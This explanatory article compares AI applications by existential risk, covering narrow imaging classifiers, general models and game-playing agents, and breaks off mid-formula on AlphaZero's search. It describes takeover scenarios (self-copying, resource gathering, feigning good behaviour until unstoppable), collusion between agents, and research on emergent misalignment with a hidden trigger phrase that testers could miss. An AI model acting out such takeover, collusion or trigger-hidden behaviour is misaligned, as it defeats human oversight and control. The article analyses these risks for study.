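# Which AI applications are plausibly safe from causing existential catastrophe, and which are not

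## The claim and the kinds of AI it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does things people once thought required a human mind, such as reading X-rays, playing chess, driving a car or writing an essay. Some researchers and campaigners think that future AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Most of them do not fear all AI equally. They commonly think that medical imaging, game-playing programs and self-driving cars pose no such danger. They worry about large language models (the models behind ChatGPT), some uses of a training method called reinforcement learning, and models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

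PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement that wants a halt to the training of AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty against building superintelligence, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft lists medical diagnosis and industrial automation among the uses that stay legal. The draft itself, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), makes the same exception for self-driving cars. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more guarded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that narrow systems for medicine, science or driving "might be operated safely" if their limits make loss of control unlikely enough.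 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued in the *New York Times* that AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the driving software of the robotaxi company Waymo will not deceive or blackmail people the way generative AI has in tests, because they operate within much narrower limits. Goforth reposted the passage in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*.

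These claims differ slightly. Marcus is concerned with misbehaviour, which may or may not lead to anything as large as extinction. PauseAI and MIRI are concerned mostly with systems that do not exist yet. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI denies that current models are an existential threat and expects that most of the next ones won't be either, but it fears that developers who keep building more powerful models will eventually build one that is. The usual comparison is therefore slightly unfair, because it sets today's tumour detectors against future language models. A fair comparison would also consider what medical imaging software will be like by then.

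### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. The second kind can happen even if people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), gives the example of a totalitarian regime so stable that nobody can ever remove it.

Grey and Segerie's scale has two grades of harm below existential. Local harms affect particular people or places, such as when an autonomous car crashes, a hiring program discriminates, or a region loses power. A missed tumour is also a local harm. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but humanity can recover from them. Grey and Segerie's historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Existential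 harms differ from these more by being permanent than by killing more people.

In this debate, a system is therefore "safe" if it is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe or contribute materially to one. A car whose software kills a pedestrian is dangerous but may still be safe in this sense, and a chatbot that has never hurt anyone may be unsafe.

Track records also help less than they do elsewhere in engineering. The AI Incident Database, a public register, documents over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, but we cannot build a similar record of existential catastrophes because humanity would not get to learn from the first one. Any argument that an application is safe therefore has to be based on what the system can do, what its training steers it towards, and what people can do with it.

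### How these systems learn

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives the output. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each value counts in the next layer, and training means adjusting these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network acquires these rules through training, without a programmer writing them.

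Training on labelled examples, or supervised learning, is the simplest method. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest scans and radiologists have marked each one "tumour" or "no tumour". The network takes a scan $x$ and outputs a probability for each label. A formula, the loss, then measures how far that output was from the radiologist's label $y$. The usual choice is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

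where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. If the correct label is "tumour" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the network gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program works out which way to nudge each weight to make the loss smaller, nudges them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch of scans, thousands of times over. Then the developers freeze the weights and test the network on scans that played no part in training. The finished product turns a picture into a probability. Between pictures it does nothing.

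A large language model (LLM) starts from almost the same loss. Developers collect a huge quantity of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data. This allows training at an enormous scale. Pre-training, as this stage is known, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the international report by Bengio and colleagues. A network cannot predict such varied text well without learning much of what the text is about, including organic chemistry. Developers who want a model without some area of knowledge therefore have to take steps to keep it out.

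Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised learning again) and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. With these tools, the model can do far more than it could in a chat window alone, even though its weights are the same.

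Reinforcement learning (RL) does without correct answers. The system takes an action, the situation changes, the system receives a number (the reward), and the cycle repeats. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in future. What counts is the total over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant consequences of an action matter. In the board game Go, the designers can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and give no reward before the end of the game. Training then makes a move more likely if games with moves like it tend to end in wins.

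RL can find strategies that no person has demonstrated, as it did with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. If AlphaGo had only imitated expert games, it would have learned to play like the best humans. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on agents, attribute its superhuman play to practice on games generated from the rules. RL's ability to find new strategies also worries people, because the designers choose the reward but not the strategy. With LLMs, the reward often comes from human raters' preferences, or from an automatic check that code runs or a sum is correct.

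### Applications, models, methods and subjects

The familiar list of safe and dangerous AI mixes different kinds of categories. Medical imaging, robotics and games are applications, an LLM is a kind of model, RL is a way of training one, and biology and chemistry are areas of knowledge. Asking whether games are safer than RL compares an application with a training method that can be used for it.

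One system can fall under every heading, and it can be listed as safe under some and worrying under others. For example, AlphaGo belongs on the safe list as a game program and on the worrying list as a product of reinforcement learning.

| System | Application | Kind of model | Main training | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour classifier | Medical imaging | Image network | Labelled scans | Scans of one kind |
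| General-purpose model with extra training on scans | Medical imaging | Often an LLM that accepts images | Prediction of text and images, then labelled scans | Very broad |
| AlphaGo | Game | Network combined with search | Expert games, then RL | Go |
| PaLM-E, a Google robot model | Robotics | LLM with camera and sensor input | Prediction of text, then robot and image data | Broad |
| AlphaFold 3 | Structure prediction | Biomolecular network | Known molecular structures | Biology and chemistry |

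A hospital could buy either of the products in the top two rows as medical imaging AI, but they have little in common beyond that application. The international report uses further training on radiological images as its example of how developers adapt a general-purpose model, and such training does not guarantee that the model loses its other abilities.

The same division applies to robots, which include both welding arms that repeat a fixed path and machines that take instructions from a language model. Bengio and colleagues list PaLM-E and several other robotics models in their table of general-purpose AI, alongside GPT-5 and Claude.

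AlphaFold is the hardest case to classify. Marcus offers it as a model of well-behaved specialisation, but the international report classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because models of this type adapt to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. AlphaFold is also used in biology, one of the two subjects on the worrying list. Marcus's description and the report's both seem partly right. Nobody expects AlphaFold to harm people on its own initiative, for example by blackmailing an engineer, but people with bad intentions might still be able to misuse tools like it.

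PauseAI and MIRI exempt *narrow* systems and mention cancer diagnosis or driving as typical cases, so a defender of the usual list can fairly reply that the domains were only illustrations. For a long time the domain was a good shorthand for narrowness, since a program that read scans could do nothing else. It works less well now that developers build specialised products on top of general models. If an application is safe because it is narrow, someone has to check that the particular system is narrow, along with what it can act on, how far ahead its training makes it look, and what it knows, since these facts can't be inferred from the application's name.

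### Four routes to catastrophe

An AI system might bring about an existential catastrophe, or help to, in four ways.

One is takeover by the system itself. An AI agent with internet access might pursue a goal its operators would want to interrupt. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough agent has a reason to copy itself to other machines, gather money and influence, and behave well until nobody can stop it. This argument, which Bengio and colleagues set out in the paper on agents, does not require the AI to be malicious. According to the February 2026 international report, current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. The report's evidence stops before December 2025.

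Misuse is different because the system does what its user wants. For example, a person with little training could get laboratory instructions from a chatbot and release an engineered virus. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. These results show uncertainty about how much the models help, but they fall well short of showing that a novice could succeed.

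Cumulative social harm can begin without a rogue AI or anyone who intends harm. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI until people can no longer take them back. Or a state might link enough cameras and recognition software to make opposition permanently impossible. A face recognition network can learn from labelled pictures in much the same way as a tumour classifier, so even a narrow, passive system with no goals can contribute to this kind of harm.

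The last route is helping to build more dangerous AI. A coding model that does nothing worse than write efficient training software could still speed the development of a dangerous successor. Scher and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, within months or a few years of becoming able to do that research. The independent forecasts they cite have median dates for reaching that threshold between 2028 and 2033. Grey and Segerie classify self-improvement as a form of misalignment, their term for AI that pursues the wrong goals. It makes sense to count it separately when sorting applications, because the system that helps may not be the one that does the damage.

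People who agree on the list of routes disagree about how severe the outcome of each could be. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted bioweapons, wars, mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power, and they consider only disempowerment by AI irreversible. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as existential too. If only takeover can be irreversible, many more applications are safe, because an application then only has to be unable to take over and not speed the arrival of something that can.

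If the other routes can end in permanent loss as well, an application is plausibly safe only when all four are closed or very weak. The reason is simple probability. Write $p_1, \dots, p_4$ for the chance that a given application leads to catastrophe by each route. The overall chance $P$ satisfies

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4.$$

If three of the routes each have a one in a billion chance of causing catastrophe and the fourth has a one in a hundred chance, the total risk is about one in a hundred. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the inequality shows why a good argument about one route does not carry over to the rest. Marcus's point about narrow operating limits is relevant to takeover, but it doesn't settle whether the same software could help a poisoner, a police state or a laboratory building the next model.

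An application can count as safe if the fourth route is very weak, because that route is never entirely absent. A profitable scan-reading product brings revenue to chip makers and experience to engineers, and some of both will end up in frontier AI. So will some of the revenue from video games and office software. The definition of safety includes the word "materially" so that such small contributions don't make every application count as unsafe. The test is whether an application makes catastrophe noticeably more likely than it would be without that application.

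## Narrow scope, tested on medical imaging

People usually consider medical imaging safe because the software is narrow. This argument works well for a simple tumour classifier but is much weaker for medical products that run on general models.

### What makes a system narrow

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls an AI system narrow if its developers trained it for a particular task or a small set of tasks and would have to retrain it for new ones. His second description is more useful for judging safety: a narrow system's scope (the subjects it deals with) and behaviour (the kinds of thing it does) are predictable, although its results may not be. A top chess program plays moves that no human could have predicted, but it does nothing except play chess.

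The scope, behaviour and results of a general-purpose system can all be unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre thinks language models are broad systems even though they are trained only to predict words, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities. Some people still call them narrow because of that single training task, which Aguirre considers misleading.

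The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same distinction to set its scope. It excludes narrow AI but notes that narrow AI can also pose significant risks. A model that only designs poisons would be just as narrow as one that only finds tumours. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it is narrow therefore has to explain which danger the narrowness removes.

### The argument from scope

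The danger in question is takeover. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on agents, argue roughly as follows:

1. To escape human control, an AI system would need broad knowledge, including how to persuade people, how to break into computers and how institutions work.
2. A narrow system lacks that knowledge.
3. A narrow system therefore cannot escape human control by itself.

The conclusion holds even for systems that are far better than people at their own task. Narrow systems already outperform people at chess, at predicting protein structures and, according to Bengio and colleagues, at detecting cancer in medical images. They think these systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape. In their takeover scenario, a rogue AI would have to plan carefully, acquire resources, gain influence by manipulating, bribing or hacking people, and finally disempower humanity, for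 example with engineered bioweapons. Until robots are as dexterous and common as people, it would also need human workers to maintain its electricity supply and hardware. Making a tumour detector much more accurate would not help it do any of this.

The Morris worm is a partial counterexample to the premise that escape takes broad knowledge. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It reached thousands of computers, and Morris could not stop it. Its ability to break into computers was enough to escape his control, without any knowledge of psychology or institutions. But administrators removed it from their machines within days. A lasting escape, with capable people trying to stop it, probably does take more than one skill, though some single skills are clearly more dangerous than others.

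Bengio and colleagues allow for this by saying that developers should pick the domain carefully, so that the narrow system has no expert knowledge of areas that would help it escape, such as persuasion and hacking. With that condition, the argument supports the safety of a superhuman tumour detector but not of a superhuman hacking program, even though both are narrow.

The premise that a narrow system lacks other knowledge is easy to defend for an image classifier, because whatever it has learned, it can only output a probability or a mark on a picture. Such networks do sometimes learn more than anyone intended. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which human experts could not do. This is a good reason to worry about discrimination, but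 the extra knowledge was still about pictures of bodies and would not help a system get past a firewall.

The argument covers only a system acting alone, so it does not settle what several narrow systems could do together.

### Narrow systems in combination

Bengio and colleagues themselves name two exceptions, one of which is collusion. If two AI agents can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to. For example, an agent good at hacking and one good at persuasion could each supply a skill the other lacks.

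In symbols, let $R$ be the set of skills that an escape requires, and let $S_i$ be the skills of the $i$-th system. The argument from scope shows that no single system has everything it needs:

$$R \not\subseteq S_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

It does not follow that the systems lack the skills between them, because it is still possible that

$$R \subseteq S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_n.$$

For that possibility to be dangerous, the systems must also have goals that cooperation would serve and some way to communicate. An ordinary tumour classifier has neither. Bengio and colleagues do not count a standard classifier as goal-directed, although they would say it has a preference if its designers weighted one answer twice as heavily as another. Designers of cancer detectors often do something like this, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. Such a preference is a goal only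 in a very weak sense. The classifier keeps no memory from one scan to the next, cannot send messages to other systems, and outputs only an assessment of the scan.

The other exception is a narrow AI that finds a way to create more capable versions of itself. This takes skill at AI research, which a system could have without knowing much else. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) lists several early examples of narrow programs that improve AI, including ones that searched for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what these programs searched through. A system for reading mammograms has no such skill, but software that works on AI itself isn't necessarily harmless just because it is narrow.

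Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was interested in a much larger version of this idea. He expected advances in AI to let people automate more and more human tasks, including, piece by piece, the tasks that make up AI research. The result would be a growing collection of AI services, each with its own job, including services that develop new services. A society could then have something as capable as a general superintelligence without any single system in it being a general agent. Drexler found this reassuring because developers could test each product thoroughly before release, and a product with a bounded task would have no need to preserve itself or acquire resources. He also thought that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, so he was more optimistic on this point than Bengio and colleagues.

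Drexler's account gives less support to the argument that narrow scope makes AI safe, because he describes how a collection of narrow services can add up to a general system. He accepts that such a system would bring many risks. AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier for somebody to build the dangerous kind of agent. A regulator who approved each service separately because it was narrow might never examine what the services could do together.

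Drexler also separates the breadth of a system's task from the breadth of its knowledge. In his example, a superb translation program might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but it would still only turn one text into another. Each job would end when the text was finished, so the program would have no reason to plan beyond it. If this is right, broad knowledge alone does not make a system dangerous, which fits the common view that takeover requires both breadth and agency. But someone who obtained the weights could retrain the system to use its knowledge of chemistry for another purpose, which would not be possible with a network trained only on mammograms.

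### What an imaging system does in a clinic

The best evidence on how such software performs comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas. The score determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images. The radiologists could see the marks, but they made the decision.

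*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These matter because they include those the readers missed.

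| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support passed. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), although it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44%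 reduction in screen reading for radiologists.

MASAI tested radiologists working with software, so it did not measure how well the software would do alone. Its results still show that a system can be very useful to people even if it handles only one kind of image. This supports Marcus's view in *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025) that the race to build AI that can do almost anything misses how AI could benefit people.

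The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also puts the total at just over 1,600. Most of these devices work with images. According to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), Golshani and Joseph examined 1,430 entries dated up to December 2025 and found that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of them.

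In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of the devices on the list as of early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. So there is little public evidence that most authorised devices improve patient outcomes. This is a serious problem for medicine, but it has almost no bearing on existential risk, because even a useless device is confined to its one task.

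The list also doesn't reliably show how many devices are narrow. FDA staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and the agency warns that it is incomplete. In July 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses. Without such tags, readers can't easily tell a mammogram classifier from a product that contains a language model.

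### How a classifier fails

Image classifiers can fail badly in ways that are hard to spot. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a pattern that works in the training data but does not reflect what people care about.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore predict pneumonia quite well by identifying where an X-ray came from, and networks were extremely good at identifying this.

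The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs looked like, scored 0.861. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's score dropped to 0.815. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found similar shortcuts in networks for detecting COVID-19.

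These failures fit Aguirre's description of narrow AI well. The results were wrong in ways the developers had not foreseen, but the systems' scope and behaviour stayed the same. A pneumonia network that has learned to recognise hospitals still takes an X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia.

### How much harm a bad classifier could do

Consider a hypothetical national screening programme that relies on one classifier. It screens 1,000,000 women, of whom 6,000 have breast cancer. This is a realistic rate, a little below the seven or so per 1,000 that the figures for MASAI's control group imply. The number of missed cancers is

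$$M = N\pi(1-s),$$

where $N$ is the number of women, $\pi$ is the share with cancer and $s$ is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 85% the programme misses 900 cancers. Now suppose that the hospitals install new X-ray machines, the classifier handles the new images badly, and sensitivity falls to 60%. The programme misses 2,400 cancers, which is 1,500 more. Many of those women will start treatment later than they should have, and some will die of cancers that doctors could have cured.

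That would be one of the worst failures in the history of screening, but the harm would be limited. If the classifier missed every cancer, $M$ would be 6,000, because a missed cancer can only harm someone who has one. The classifier could also raise false alarms, but sending hundreds of thousands of healthy women for biopsies would overwhelm the clinics and prompt an investigation. The harm grows in proportion to the number of people screened, and nothing in the system would spread it beyond them.

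People could also notice the fall in sensitivity and reverse it. Suppose a region screens 10,000 women a month. At 85% sensitivity it should find about 51 cancers a month, and at 60% it would find about 36. One month that low might be chance. Over three months, though, the region would find about 108 cancers instead of the expected 153, and chance would usually move that total by only about 12 in either direction. A programme that tracks its results would see that something was wrong. It could then go back to the old software, or to two radiologists, and call the women in for another scan.

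A programme that kept no such records might take years to notice. If hospitals share a supplier, one fault affects all of them at once, whereas different radiologists tend to make different mistakes. If the health service had used the saved reading time to employ fewer radiologists, it could not simply go back to having two of them read each mammogram. These problems can make a small disaster larger, but it is hard to see how they could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because the people who would have to fix the classifier would still be alive and in charge.

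### Medical products that run on general models

A hospital could instead buy a general model with extra training on scans. It might draft a report from an X-ray, answer the doctor's questions about it and look up the patient's history. In August 2026 the FDA warned in a discussion paper that medical devices using generative AI may introduce risks that traditional AI-enabled devices don't. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such systems can accept open-ended requests, do several different tasks and give different answers to similar inputs. This is close to Aguirre's description of general-purpose AI.

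In a paper summarized by the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA suggests judging the risk of these products by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It also suggests testing the products somewhat as medical schools test physicians, starting with benchmark questions and then confirming the results in clinics. The paper is only a basis for discussion, with comments due by 19 October 2026.

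These scales make sense for protecting patients, but neither measures what else the model could do. A product that only drafts reports, which a radiologist must check and sign, would rank fairly low on the scale of autonomy, yet the same weights might also be able to write software or explain how to culture a virus. The FDA raises foundation models as a separate topic, and The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The FDA's purpose in this monitoring is to make sure that the device keeps working properly.

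So a system with a narrow use can still have broad capabilities. A restrictive interface can help a lot, because a model that receives only X-rays and returns only a filled-in form has little opportunity to do anything else. But that restriction no longer holds if a later version adds a chat window or access to hospital email, or if someone steals the weights. A product can also keep its name while becoming less narrow. Aguirre's examples of narrow AI include the voice assistant Alexa, which Amazon relaunched in 2025 on top of large language models.

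Extra training on a narrow task can change a general model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When asked open questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

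The control experiments help explain this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model learned to write the same insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. The original training therefore probably taught the model something about what sort of assistant it is, as well as how to write bad code. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have missed the problem.

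Medical data can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on sets of harmful advice, including one of bad medical advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to about 40% of the time.

The same mistake in training would affect a simple tumour classifier far less. If somebody trained it on deliberately wrong labels, it would get worse at finding tumours. It could not start recommending that humanity be enslaved, because it has no way to express such a view and nothing in its training would have given it one. A general model uses the same weights for medical questions and everything else, so training on one subject can affect the rest.

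These experiments are limited evidence about hospital products. The researchers deliberately used harmful training data, which is quite different from a company training a model on accurate radiology reports. Nasty answers in a chat window are also far less serious than a takeover. But the experiments do undermine the inference that further training only on medicine can change only a model's medical behaviour. Developers have to test for other changes, and the version with the trigger phrase shows that the tests may not be enough.

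Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefits of a general model without its breadth. A safe general system, one without goals of its own, could generate training examples for a single domain, which developers could use to train a separate narrow system. The hospital would then install only the narrow one. If the domain were chest X-rays, the new network would not need to learn about hacking or persuasion, so the argument from scope would apply to it again. However, this approach requires someone to build the safe general system first.

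### Whether the distinction is real

Some critics doubt that "general" intelligence means anything definite enough to base rules on. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls it an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. Tess Malone's summary of the article recommends specific rules in each area instead of a single AI law, so that doctors would regulate medical AI and lawyers would handle copyright. On this view, sorting AI by how close it comes to general intelligence has no scientific basis.

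The critics have a point about labels. Aguirre agrees with Marcus and lists AlphaFold in his table of narrow AI. His disagreement with the international report is partly about versions, but it also shows that there is no agreed number of tasks at which a system stops being narrow.

A distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, however, as with tall and short people. Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence, goals and freedom to act as matters of degree, and Aguirre treats generality the same way. One could measure a system's breadth, at least roughly, by collecting a large set of tasks from many fields, allowing a small fixed amount of extra training for each, and counting the share that the system can do about as well as a competent person:

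$$B = \frac{\text{tasks done competently}}{\text{tasks tried}}.$$

A mammogram classifier would score close to zero, because it cannot take in most of the tasks. AlphaFold 3 would score slightly higher, and GPT-4o much higher. The exact score would depend on which tasks were in the set and how hard the testers tried to get good performance, so $B$ is only a rough measure, but it is precise enough to distinguish a mammogram classifier from GPT-4o. To judge the risk of takeover, testers could also use a much smaller set of tasks, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and copying software to new machines. A system that failed all of them would be narrow in the way that matters to the argument, whatever else it could do.

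Mueller's preference for separate rules in each area suits narrow systems well. Medical regulators know far more than anyone else about what happens when a mammogram classifier goes wrong, and they don't need a theory of general intelligence to deal with it. The approach runs into difficulty when the same general model underlies a radiology product, a legal research tool and a programming assistant. Every regulator could approve the use it is responsible for without anyone having tested what the model can do when it has a code shell and no human reviews its work.

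## Agency, tested on game-playing programs

A tumour classifier is both narrow and passive, so we cannot tell from it which property makes it safe. Game-playing programs are a better test because they are narrow but not passive. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose every move in order to win. Go programs pursue a goal with great skill and are not dangerous, so the skilled pursuit of a goal is not dangerous in itself.

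### What agency means

Agency is the degree to which a system selects actions over time to bring about some state of the world. For a Go program, that state is a won game. If the opponent blocks one plan, the program switches to another. A tumour classifier, by contrast, gives the same output for a scan whatever happens afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. For example, a chess program playing White selects moves that help White win, although the rules favour neither side. They treat goal-directedness as one component of agency, alongside intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues' definition of agency is therefore broader than the one above, which is close to what they call goal-directedness.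 The narrower definition is more useful for sorting applications, because a system can have a goal without much intelligence or access to the world.

A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, so it has a little agency and almost no intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable but does not act to bring anything about.

Autonomy is how much a system does without human input or oversight. A chess engine can suggest moves to someone studying a game or play thousands of games online unattended. It selects moves the same way in both cases, but it is much more autonomous in the second.

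None of this requires consciousness, since a program can be very good at winning without feeling anything when it wins. Aguirre notes that even the most dangerous kind of AI would not clearly need to be sentient.

### What a takeover would require

A simple way to sort systems by takeover risk is to ask whether they combine general knowledge with agency. General knowledge here means training on a domain, such as internet text rather than Go positions, that is broad enough to resemble the real world and includes a lot of information about it. Agency means steering towards some outcome over a long period.

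| | Little agency | Strong agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow knowledge** | Tumour classifier | AlphaGo |
| **General knowledge** | Language model that only continues text | General model that pursues long-term goals |

According to this scheme, only a system in the bottom right could take over by itself. Access may be a third condition. A general and strongly agentic system that could only output moves in noughts and crosses would find it hard to escape, although it is hard to prove that it couldn't.

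The scheme covers takeover but not misuse, so a system in the bottom left of the table could still be dangerous if misused. Systems can also move within the table. Bengio and colleagues do not consider a model to be goal-directed if it is trained only to predict human text, but they point out that later training usually gives it goals. Even without that training, another program can move the model from left to right by writing a goal into its input and carrying out whatever it proposes.

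Aguirre instead uses autonomy, generality and intelligence. He sees the danger in systems that are high in all three, a combination he thinks only humans have so far. Generality corresponds roughly to general knowledge, and autonomy overlaps with both agency and access. Adding intelligence excludes systems that have broad knowledge and a goal but are too incompetent to make progress toward it.

The two schemes differ on a highly capable general planner that needs a person to approve each action. The first classifies it as dangerous because it has general knowledge and agency, unless the approval step actually limits its access. Aguirre's scheme places it outside the danger zone because its autonomy is low. He seems right as long as the people approving the actions understand the purpose of each action. If they approve hundreds of steps a day that they can't follow, the system is effectively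 autonomous.

Both schemes classify AlphaGo the same way. It is highly skilled, has a clear goal, and can play whole games without help, but it has no general knowledge.

### How a program learns to win

AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which adapts this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules of the game.

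Its neural network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each move. The second, $v$, estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An untrained network's outputs are useless, but AlphaZero improves on them by tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move:

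1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position and suggests which moves to try from there.
3. The program passes the value back along the line and updates the average for every move that led there.
4. After many repetitions, the program plays a move that the search has visited often.

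To choose which line to follow, the search favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. A standard formula for this picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

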